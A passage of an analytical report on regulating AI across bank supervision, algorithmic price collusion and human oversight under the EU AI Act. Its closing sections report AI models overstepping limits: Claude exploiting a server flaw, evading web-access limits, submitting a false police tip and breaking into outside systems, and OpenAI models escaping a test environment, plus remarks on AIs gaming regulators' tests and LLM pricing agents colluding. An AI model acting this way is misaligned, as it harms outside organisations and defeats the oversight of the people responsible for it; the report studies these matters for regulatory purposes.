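Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to have their own AI systems, which they call engines, linked directly to banks' AI systems. An authority's engine could query each bank's system about how it would react to, say, a sudden fall in bond prices. It would add up the responses, send the combined effect back to the banks' systems and repeat the query until the direction of the process was clear. The Bank of England ran a slower exercise of this kind with financial firms in 2024. The links would widen the channel through which supervisors learn about banks, and might reveal that many systems would sell at the same moment. But Danielsson and Uthemann also warn that banks' systems optimise against whatever authorities require them to report. A bank's AI could do the same with these queries and return answers that look safe.

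Another proposal is for the central bank to commit in advance to lend when market indicators reach set levels, with no human decision at the time. If investors know that it will step in once prices have fallen by a certain amount, strategies that pay off only after a larger fall are no longer attractive. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that this could prevent some runs from starting, whereas AI investors that expect the central bank to be slow have a reason to run early.

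The central bank does not need AI to lend automatically. Automatic lending is a blanket response, much like the pause in futures trading, and helps regardless of what started the panic. The part of the plan best suited to machine speed is therefore also the closest to the simple rules that Haldane and Madouros favoured. The main drawback of automatic lending is that banks may take more risk if they can count on being rescued, or even push prices towards the trigger. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that banks should agree collateral in advance and that the central bank should lend less than the collateral is worth.

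Danielsson and Uthemann's most ambitious idea is an engine that would test possible interventions during a crisis and carry out the best one, either automatically or under human supervision. Their own arguments count against it. They write that AI learns from past data but every crisis is different, and that no dataset shows how future politicians, bankers and central bankers will behave. They made a similar point in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023), that machine learning struggles with crises because they are rare and unique. They conclude that banks' AI is least reliable when the decisions matter most, and the same must be true of a central bank's AI.

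Ashby's emphasis on repetition suggests that AI engines are better suited to finding gaps in the capital rules than to managing crises. Banks report positions every day and try many variations of the same tricks, so an engine that looks for gaps has plenty of cases to learn from and could greatly enlarge a supervisor's capacity. Crises are rare, so a supervisor who used an engine to manage them would be entrusting decisions to a system with very few cases to learn from.

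In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Danielsson and Uthemann estimate that a capable private AI engine costs hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and they doubt that most authorities could build one. They recommend that authorities work with domestic suppliers. They also warn that when an AI decision disrupts a market, it may be impossible to tell whether the bank, its executives, the supplier or the developers were responsible. An authority that let an engine intervene by itself would have the same problem.

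### What supervisors do with AI now

Supervisors' use of AI is spreading quickly but remains shallow. In Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026), nine of 35 supervisory institutions reported no use of AI. About three-quarters therefore used it, up from 24.2 per cent a year earlier. They most commonly used it for summarising.

Surveys that ask about deeper use give much lower figures. S&P Global's *Closing the gap* cites a December 2025 report by the Cambridge SupTech Lab, which studies supervisors' technology. The report found that only 2 per cent of supervisory authorities had put generative AI into widespread use, compared with 30 per cent of financial firms. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) describes a separate Cambridge survey, carried out between October 2025 and January 2026, in which two in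 ten regulators reported advanced adoption of AI and firms were adopting it at more than twice the rate. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of financial technology companies and 45 per cent of traditional institutions in the same survey said they used AI agents.

Official bodies describe a similar stage of development. A survey in the BIS's *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (2025) found central banks experimenting with AI, including in economic research and statistics. IOSCO (2026), the international organisation of securities regulators, surveyed 49 jurisdictions and found that authorities increasingly want to build such technology into their core work, partly to receive and analyse information sooner.

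People still make the decisions at central banks. In a survey by a forum for central banks and public investors, more than 60 per cent of responding central banks said AI did not yet support their core operations. The others used it mainly for basic work such as summarising data and scanning markets. finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks* quotes one participant as saying that "decisions must remain with people". NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar* (2025) reports that the respondents' main fear was that AI-driven behaviour could "accelerate future crises". Danielsson and Uthemann share this fear but draw the opposite conclusion.

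The Cambridge report urges regulators to adopt AI agents to match the systems they oversee. It also found that 69 per cent of all respondents, and 76 per cent of those in the industry, relied on OpenAI, according to a longer version of the Reuters story in The Star. A supervisor who buys the same model as the banks may miss the same risks that the banks' systems miss.

### Where the capital rules stand

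In the United States, regulators have been retreating from plans to raise banks' capital requirements. Their 2023 proposal for completing Basel III would have raised requirements by an estimated 16 per cent for the bank holding companies it covered. A revised plan in 2024 lowered the increase to 9 per cent for the largest banks. In November 2025 three federal agencies eased an extra leverage requirement for the largest banks. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) explains that in March 2026 the agencies issued new proposals that rescinded the 2023 version.

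Michelle Bowman, who heads supervision at the Federal Reserve, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a vote on the final rules by the end of the year, as Schroeder reported in *Bowman* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), she gave no new estimate of the rules' effect on capital but said they would make requirements reflect risk better. Haldane and Madouros had warned against this aim where risks are hard to estimate.

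The Federal Reserve has also changed its *stress tests*, which estimate how much capital large banks would lose in an imaginary recession. On 30 September 2026 its board voted 6–1 to average the results over two years and to invite comments each year on the scenarios and models (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) said it made the changes to increase transparency and public accountability and to make capital requirements less volatile. Outsiders may now find mistakes in the models, but a bank with capable AI could search for investments that do well in the published scenario and badly in others. Averaging also delays the full effect of a worse result on the bank's capital requirement.

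The American rules are still unfinished more than a decade after regulators agreed on the core Basel standards. Regulators can set the size of a buffer through a process this slow, but they can't use it to close gaps as fast as AI might find them. Supervisors who want to keep up need the power to act between rule revisions, and probably AI tools to help them find the gaps.

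## Pricing algorithms: regulating conduct that no one agreed to

A bank supervisor can declare a level of capital too low without proving that anyone did wrong. Competition authorities mostly can't declare a price too high, because the law forbids competitors to agree on high prices but doesn't forbid the prices themselves. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each keeps its price high because it expects the other to match any cut. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. Drivers pay as much as they would if the owners had agreed on the price, but in 1993 the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

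*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the main reasons for this gap. Judges cannot observe sellers' intentions, and a seller who colludes tacitly looks much like one who just pays attention to rivals. An order to stop would also be hard to write. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote in 1988 that an enforceable remedy was "close to impossible to devise", because a court cannot tell a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. Prosecutors therefore look for signs of contact, such as meetings and emails. Programs that learn by themselves to keep prices high leave no such signs, and their owners may not know that the programs are doing this.

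### Learning to keep prices high

In 2020, the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello simulated a market in which pairs of competing programs each set a price every round. The programs used Q-learning to learn by trial and error how profitable each price was in each situation. They could see past prices but could not communicate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they settled on prices above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the other cut too, and both gradually returned to the old price. In economic theory, the same pattern of punishing a price cut and then returning to the higher price holds cartels together.

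Other researchers doubted this reading. Den Boer and colleagues re-examined the simulations and found too little evidence that such programs systematically learn to collude. Abada and Lambin showed that similar prices can result when programs explore too few alternatives. Q-learning also took too long to train to be practical for most shops. Newer methods based on neural networks can reach collusive prices sooner, but *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found this in only some runs.

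The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu inferred which stations had adopted it from abrupt changes in how they set prices. In the 2020 version of the study, where two stations competed locally, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted the software but did not rise if only one did. The data cannot show what the programs had learned, but better forecasting alone does not easily explain this pattern, because it should have helped a single adopter too.

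### Language models as price setters

Large language models need no training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices in the same kind of market for 300 rounds at a time. In each round, an agent saw all prices from the previous 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation or that the competitor was a program.

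Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two instructions. One repeated the importance of profit, while the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A shopkeeper choosing between the two wordings would have no reason to expect these results.

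The agents' notes suggested that they set high prices to avoid a price war. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main results also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

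But this kind of collusion can break down. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one factor at a time among agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent had instructions to maximise long-term profit, and a "short-sighted" one did not.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
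| One with more data on rivals' prices, one with less | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A language model paired with a Q-learning program also stayed near competitive prices. Keppo and colleagues conclude that authorities should encourage diversity among pricing algorithms.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives reason to doubt that diversity is enough. Lee put four sellers in a market where each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each seller earns 0.08 a round if all four charge the competitive price and 0.20 if all four charge the monopoly price. But a seller who cuts to 1.50 while the others stay at the monopoly price earns 0.34, so collusion ought to be hard to sustain. Over 20 runs of 200 rounds, groups of four Claude agents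 still captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from collusion, and groups of four Gemini agents captured 72 per cent. DeepSeek agents captured 24 per cent. GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

Mixing the models made no significant difference on average. Markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, and markets that included Claude tended to be less collusive. Lee used each company's cheapest model with little or no reasoning, so this ranking may not apply to stronger models. Nobody could have predicted the mixed markets from the single-model ones, and that probably holds for stronger models too.

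A regulator who wanted to forecast prices from the algorithms would face great variety. Four sellers choosing among four models can form 35 different mixtures, of which Lee tested 11. If each seller also chooses between two wordings of the instructions, there are 330 mixtures, and each new model would add more. Telling the agents not to collude may not prevent it. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to such instructions, but Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did.

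### Banning a class of conduct or judging each case

American competition law has *per se* rules, which ban a type of conduct whatever its effects, and a *rule of reason*, under which a court weighs the effects in each case. A per se rule resembles a blanket response because the enforcer only has to prove that the conduct took place. Under the rule of reason, the court has to reach a separate answer for each market.

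The main American case concerned software that many competitors shared. RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords a program that recommends rents. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued it, alleging that landlords were supplying confidential data that the program used to align their rents. The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data to set rents and stop training its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). It must also end the market surveys it used to gather such information, according to ProPublica. A court-appointed monitor checks compliance. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025).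 A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy".

The settlement bans a class of inputs, so the monitor needs to know which data enter the software, but not how the software turns them into rents. This makes monitoring much simpler, and the experiment in which unequal access to data cut the price rise from 22 to 7 per cent gives some support to the idea that data matter. But the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment used only their own sales figures and prices that everyone could see, so the same restrictions would not have affected them.

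California's AB 325, which took effect in 2026, applies to every industry. An early draft, described by the California State Assembly, would have covered anyone who used a shared pricing algorithm and should have known certain facts about it. The narrower final version forbids using a shared algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's prices. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the law also makes it easier to bring a case, because complaints no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Plaintiffs must still prove conspiracy or coercion case by case, and Mondaq doubts that the law covers much that was previously legal. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes the legislature's assurance that businesses with "their own proprietary pricing tools remain unaffected".

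New York's 2025 law covers only rents but is closer to a ban on a class of conduct. It applies to software that collects rental data from several owners and recommends rents. Landlords who follow the recommendations with reckless disregard can be liable even if they have never met another landlord. San Francisco's 2024 ordinance goes further. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, classify it as an outright ban on rent-setting algorithms and object that it also bans those that promote competition.

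Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids *concerted practices* as well as agreements. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, a Lithuanian booking system had sent travel agencies a message saying that it would cap their online discounts at 3 per cent. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies took part if they knew of the message and did not object. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is as responsible for its pricing algorithm as for an employee under its control. But firms may adapt independently to their rivals' prices, so two programs that learned separately are probably outside the ban. Germany's cartel office has a broader power. Since 2023 it has been able to order changes in a market where competition is seriously and persistently impaired, even if no firm has broken the law. British regulators have had a similar power for longer. Regulators can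 use these powers without finding an agreement, but only after a long investigation of a particular market.

An even wider ban, on all signalling between algorithms, would do harm. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that for a broad class of learning programs, in some situations a program cannot make full use of what it observes without putting valuable information into its pricing history. A regulator that suppressed all such information would also stop programs from learning to compete. Hartline and colleagues direct this argument partly at the California and New York laws, but it is stronger against a general ban than against California's final text, which does not restrict separate algorithms.

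### An audit that ignores the algorithm

A regulator could inspect pricing algorithms instead of banning them, but a neural network's code reveals little about how it will behave, and the regulator can test only a tiny fraction of the situations it might meet. A program could also behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did when their emissions were measured. Hartline and colleagues propose testing the seller's actual conduct instead. The auditor checks whether the seller could have earned more by charging different prices, given what its competitors were charging at the time.

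In an invented example, a shop buys an item for £5 and can sell it for £10, £9 or £7. It can tell in advance whether a day will be busy or quiet. Over 100 days it charges £10 on the 60 busy days and £7 on the 40 quiet ones.

| Price | Sales on a busy day | Profit | Sales on a quiet day | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 20 | £100 | 0 | £0 |
| £9 | 28 | £112 | 5 | £20 |
| £7 | 40 | £80 | 30 | £60 |

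The shop earns £84 a day on average. If it had charged £9 whenever it charged £10, it would have earned £12 more on each busy day, or £7.20 a day over the whole period. No other price would have done better on the quiet days. The £7.20 is the shop's *calibrated regret*, also called swap regret. In symbols, it is

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)],

where p_t is the price in round t, u_t is the profit that a price would have brought in that round, T is the number of rounds, and σ is any rule that replaces each price the seller used with another.

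A competing shop takes the extra £12, while the regret of a shop that holds back for fear of retaliation stays high. In Lee's market, a seller at the monopoly price forgoes at least 0.14 a round, more than half of what it earns. A simpler test would compare the shop's profit with what the best single price would have earned. In the example, that price is £9, which would have earned only £75.20 a day, so the shop would pass the simpler test. Replacing each price separately closes this loophole and still lets sellers raise prices together for good reasons, as hotels in a business district do on weekdays.

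This partly answers Breyer's objection that no court could write the order. A court could order a seller to keep its regret low, because algorithms exist that do so whatever its competitors do. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that, under a condition on how much rewards differ, these algorithms belong to a class that cannot collude.

### How much data the audit needs

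The auditor cannot see how many items the shop would have sold at £9 on a day when it charged £10. The 2024 audit therefore requires the algorithm to try every price occasionally, at random, and to record the probability of each. To estimate average daily sales at £9, the auditor divides the sales on each £9 day by the probability of charging £9 that day, and counts zero for days at other prices. If the probability is one in twenty and the shop sells 28 items, the auditor counts 560. This gives the right average over many days. The 2025 version lets sellers avoid some prices, but assumes the worst about sales at prices they never tried.

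Hartline and colleagues prove that the audit is reliable after

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k·p_max/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

rounds. Here k is the number of possible prices, p_max is the highest of them, α is the accepted chance of error, r is the regret the regulator will tolerate, and π is the lowest probability with which the algorithm tries any price. Take ten prices, a 5 per cent chance of error, a tolerated regret of 5 per cent of the highest price, and a probability of at least 1 per cent for each price. The formula then gives about 6.8 billion rounds. A petrol station that changed its price ten times a day would need almost two million years.

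The formula gives a number of rounds that is always sufficient, so a real audit might need far fewer. With three prices, each tried at least 10 per cent of the time, it gives about 5 million rounds, which a large online shop could reach if every visitor counted as a round. But the shop would be choosing prices at random much of the time, at its own expense. Hartline and colleagues accept that the method suits online markets with many transactions. Local rents and petrol, where the concern about pricing software is greatest, are not markets of that kind.

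### When the right outcome is hard to measure

The audit supports the idea that a regulator need not model an algorithm if it can measure the right outcome. It also fits the weak reading of the good regulator theorem, which requires the regulator only to distinguish the cases that call for different responses. But the auditor still needs to know something about the seller, above all its costs. If the shop in the example had paid £6.50 for each item, prices of £10 and £9 would have been equally profitable on busy days and its regret would have been zero. An auditor who could not rule out a cost of £6.50 would have to pass the shop.

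Learning programs can end up in this position without anyone lying. Hartline and colleagues ran 100 simulations of two Q-learning sellers, each lasting a million rounds. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable competitive outcome. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, enough to fail an audit with a threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was about 0.003, so the seller would have passed. Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in each market, which brings back the case-by-case work that the audit was meant to avoid. Detecting such small regrets also requires much more data. In the ten-price example, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.006 would multiply the data requirement by nearly seventy.

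A seller can also have low regret while charging high prices. A monopolist that always charges its profit-maximizing price has no regret. With two sellers instead of four, the competitive price in Lee's market would be about 1.47 instead of 1.33, and both sellers could charge it and pass the audit. The audit can detect a failure to compete, but it can't correct high prices that result from having too few sellers.

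Auditing only some of the sellers would leave another gap. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove that if one seller adopts a low-regret algorithm and a second then optimises against it, prices can come close to the monopoly level without either seller making threats. An audit of the first seller would find nothing wrong. Hartline and colleagues answer that the second seller would have high regret, which is true but helps only if the regulator audits both.

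Some sellers would fail the test without colluding. The GPT agents whose prices drifted above the monopoly level, for example, hurt themselves as well as their customers. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, sees it as an advantage that the test identifies algorithms that make statistical mistakes as well as those that learn to collude. Identifying both is reasonable for a rule about which algorithms firms may use, but not for a criminal charge of price-fixing.

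Finally, the audit works after the fact. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) argues that such audits detect collusion but do not prevent it. The audit is therefore error-controlled regulation, which would be tolerable if the data came in quickly, since high prices cause harm gradually. A bigger obstacle in the United States is that high regret is not an agreement, so legislators would have to change the law before a seller could be punished for failing the audit. The audit would be easier to combine with the German and British powers to intervene in a market that works badly.

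## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

A regret audit judges a seller's program by what it has already done. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI systems across the economy, requires that people be able to supervise certain systems while they run, and to stop them. Whether this can work depends on how much a person can follow and on how people behave when they supervise a machine that is usually right.

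### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Others are products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, or safety components of those products. Annex III does not include share trading or setting shop prices. It probably also excludes most AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting on software or markets. It covers an agent that shortlists job applicants, for example, but not one that books freight.

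The company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Under Article 26, organisations using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

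The Act requires people to check every result before acting on it for only one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data, such as a face on camera. At least two people must separately confirm each match, with exceptions for police and border authorities. For all other uses, Article 14 requires that people be able to step in but sets no frequency for their checks.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for the Annex III uses in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The regulation did not change the article's wording. It attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the bodies that will check compliance. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended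 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies that want to prepare can use a guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

### How many reviewers a thousand agents would need

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, biologists at Caltech, estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second, so almost none of that information affects what a person does.

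This figure gives a rough estimate of how many people it would take to review a company's AI agents. Suppose the company runs 1,000 agents, and every ten seconds each agent makes a 10-bit choice among 1,024 equally likely actions. Together they produce 1,000 bits per second, enough to occupy a hundred perfect reviewers. If a filter sends reviewers only one action in a hundred, 10 bits per second remain, and one reviewer can handle them by judging a new case every second without a break. Since the agents run 168 hours a week and people work about 40, the company would need at least four reviewers in shifts, plus some cover.

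The result now depends mostly on how well the filter picks out harmful actions. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful. The fleet takes 8.64 million actions a day, of which 864 are harmful, and the filter passes 86,400 to the reviewers. If it catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions, the reviewers receive 778 of them and never see the other 86. They also have to find those 778 among the 86,400, or about one in 111. A filter that chose at random would pass on only eight or nine harmful actions a day, so even perfect reviewers would miss about 99 per cent of the harmful actions.

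The estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because a reviewer only has to allow or block an agent's choice, not reproduce it. If one action in 10,000 should be blocked, the correct series of responses carries only about 0.15 bits per second for the whole fleet, far less than one person can deliver. Like Ashby's general, the reviewer has one channel for information and another for orders. The channel for orders has ample capacity, and the difficulty is in learning which actions to block. The agents may also share a fault, in which case one fix would correct a thousand errors.

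Other omissions make the estimate too optimistic. It takes one second to approve a payment but perhaps an hour to find out whether the invoice is genuine. Several actions may also cause harm together even if each is harmless alone. Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second is for practised people doing things they are good at, whereas a reviewer has to make unfamiliar judgements for hours and will get some wrong.

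### How people perform as overseers

Experiments suggest that over-reliance on AI recommendations is a serious problem. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants for 16 occupations, using a simulated AI system. People who had no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people followed them up to 90 per cent of the time. Hiring is one of the uses listed in Annex III, and the participants were free to disregard the system, as Article 14 requires human overseers to be.

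Training may not do much to reduce automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken an AI course that covered how to judge AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small and used written cases, but it tested almost exactly the kind of awareness that Article 14 relies on.

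People may also do harm by overruling a machine that is better than they are. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and to worsen them where the AI was better. If this pattern holds, checking every decision becomes less useful as AI improves, and overseers are more useful for setting limits than for second-guessing decisions.

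Overseers with a long queue of cases may approve them without really looking, which critics call rubber-stamping. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after a computer program flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, close to the pace of the single reviewer in the estimate above. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that people using its coding agent approve 93 per cent of its requests for permission. Most of these requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who almost always clicks yes has little reason to read the next request closely.

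Overseers can also lose the skills they need to notice errors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish medical centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

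Newcomers may never acquire the skills that oversight requires. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. Some ways of using the assistant, such as asking it for explanations, led to better scores. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described how automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases while taking away the routine work that kept them in practice.

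### Ashby's law as an argument about AI agents

Two papers from the summer of 2026 use the law of requisite variety to argue that current oversight of AI agents is inadequate. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) criticises companies that rely on a single audit. Because an audit happens once while a fleet of agents keeps producing new behaviour, Janssen considers an audit alone the wrong class of regulator. Janssen acknowledges that this argument is an application of Ashby's law and "not an information-theoretic proof".

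The caveat matters because a single decision can be enough if it installs a lasting regulator, as buying a thermostat does. Similarly, one audit could be enough if it confirmed that an agent had firm limits on what it could do and nobody changed those limits afterwards. Janssen's argument is much stronger where companies keep changing their agents' models, tools or instructions.

Janssen's more useful contribution concerns what a record must contain before an overseer can learn anything from it. Suppose a bank permits one agent to read confidential documents about a merger and another to send messages to the trading desk. The bank has a problem only if information from the documents ends up in the messages. A log that only lists readings and messages cannot show whether this has happened, even if it is complete and tamper-proof. The log also needs labels showing which data are confidential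 and which channels lead to traders, and links showing where the content of each message came from.

To settle whether a human could have intervened, the record also has to show who had the authority to stop the agent and how much time they had. Janssen argues that such labels and links are necessary but does not claim that they are sufficient. A planned experiment will give three panels of experts the same cases, one with bare logs, one with links added and one with both links and labels.

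Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, make a much bolder claim, that human oversight without technical help "fails mathematically, not managerially". Their argument begins with a condition that they say any oversight system must meet. Writing H(A) for the entropy of the agents' behaviour and H(O) for the variety of the oversight system, they require

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O).

But the right-hand side is the mutual information between the overseer and the agents, which can never exceed H(O). Every overseer therefore meets the condition, so it can't show that anybody's oversight fails. Even an overseer who is asleep and always does nothing meets it, because H(O) and the right-hand side are then both zero.

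Their second condition, which a system can fail, requires human variety multiplied by a gain G to be at least as large as the agents' variety. G represents the help people get from filters, summaries and similar tools, and in the example of the thousand agents it has to be 100. Telukunta and colleagues want companies to calculate this for their busiest moments and hold back any system that falls short. The condition is sensible for planning staffing, but as a law it repeats the slogan that a regulator must match the system it controls. It leaves out tolerable outcomes and blanket responses such as a stop button.

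The argument about growth is more convincing. A company that makes it easy to launch agents will soon have more of them, and the number of pairs that might affect each other grows faster than the number of agents. A company with 1,000 agents has 499,500 pairs, and one with 2,000 has almost two million. Oversight that was adequate at the start can therefore become inadequate even if no one decides to reduce it.

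Even so, one of their scenarios suggests that counting agents or pairs can be misleading. An agent mistakes a harmless login problem for a break-in and records this in a shared memory. Other agents read it and start locking accounts, and the human staff receive thousands of separate alerts. All the alerts come from one mistake, so an overseer who could trace them to the shared memory would need only one response, while one who treated each alert as a new problem could not keep up.

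### What Anthropic found on real websites, and how late

Anthropic's reports from the second half of 2026 offer evidence on how quickly people notice when agents misbehave, though they do not test Article 14 itself, because the incidents happened during the company's own evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described four kinds of unintended action by Anthropic's model Claude. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and said it had notified each agency and briefed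 the White House.

On 18 July, Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, citing other news reports). It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened. It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). The police called the delay unacceptable. They had not known that the tip came from an AI system, but it was marked as spam and does not seem to have diverted any officers. An ordinary precaution against bad tips may have limited the harm even though nobody had identified the cause.

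More serious incidents took even longer to find. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs, as Fortune (2026) reported. It found three in which Claude had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

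The search missed a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic identified these runs in August, while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a break-in from January, about seven months earlier. It then searched roughly 481 million records. A simple filter for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them, or about one in fifty, which Claude itself reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

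Human reviewers could not have done this by themselves, because at one minute per record, the 9.2 million that passed the filter would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. But the first search, also done by AI, had missed the records of the January break-in, so the later review could not have found it. In all of these cases, people found out that something was wrong by searching records afterwards, and a stop button would have been no use to them before then.

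### The European Commission's response

The Commission has so far acted on the summer's break-ins but not on the October report. In mid-October its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, the companies had volunteered documents that the office judged insufficient. Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

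*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were running tests. Others argue the incidents could count as failures to assess risk.

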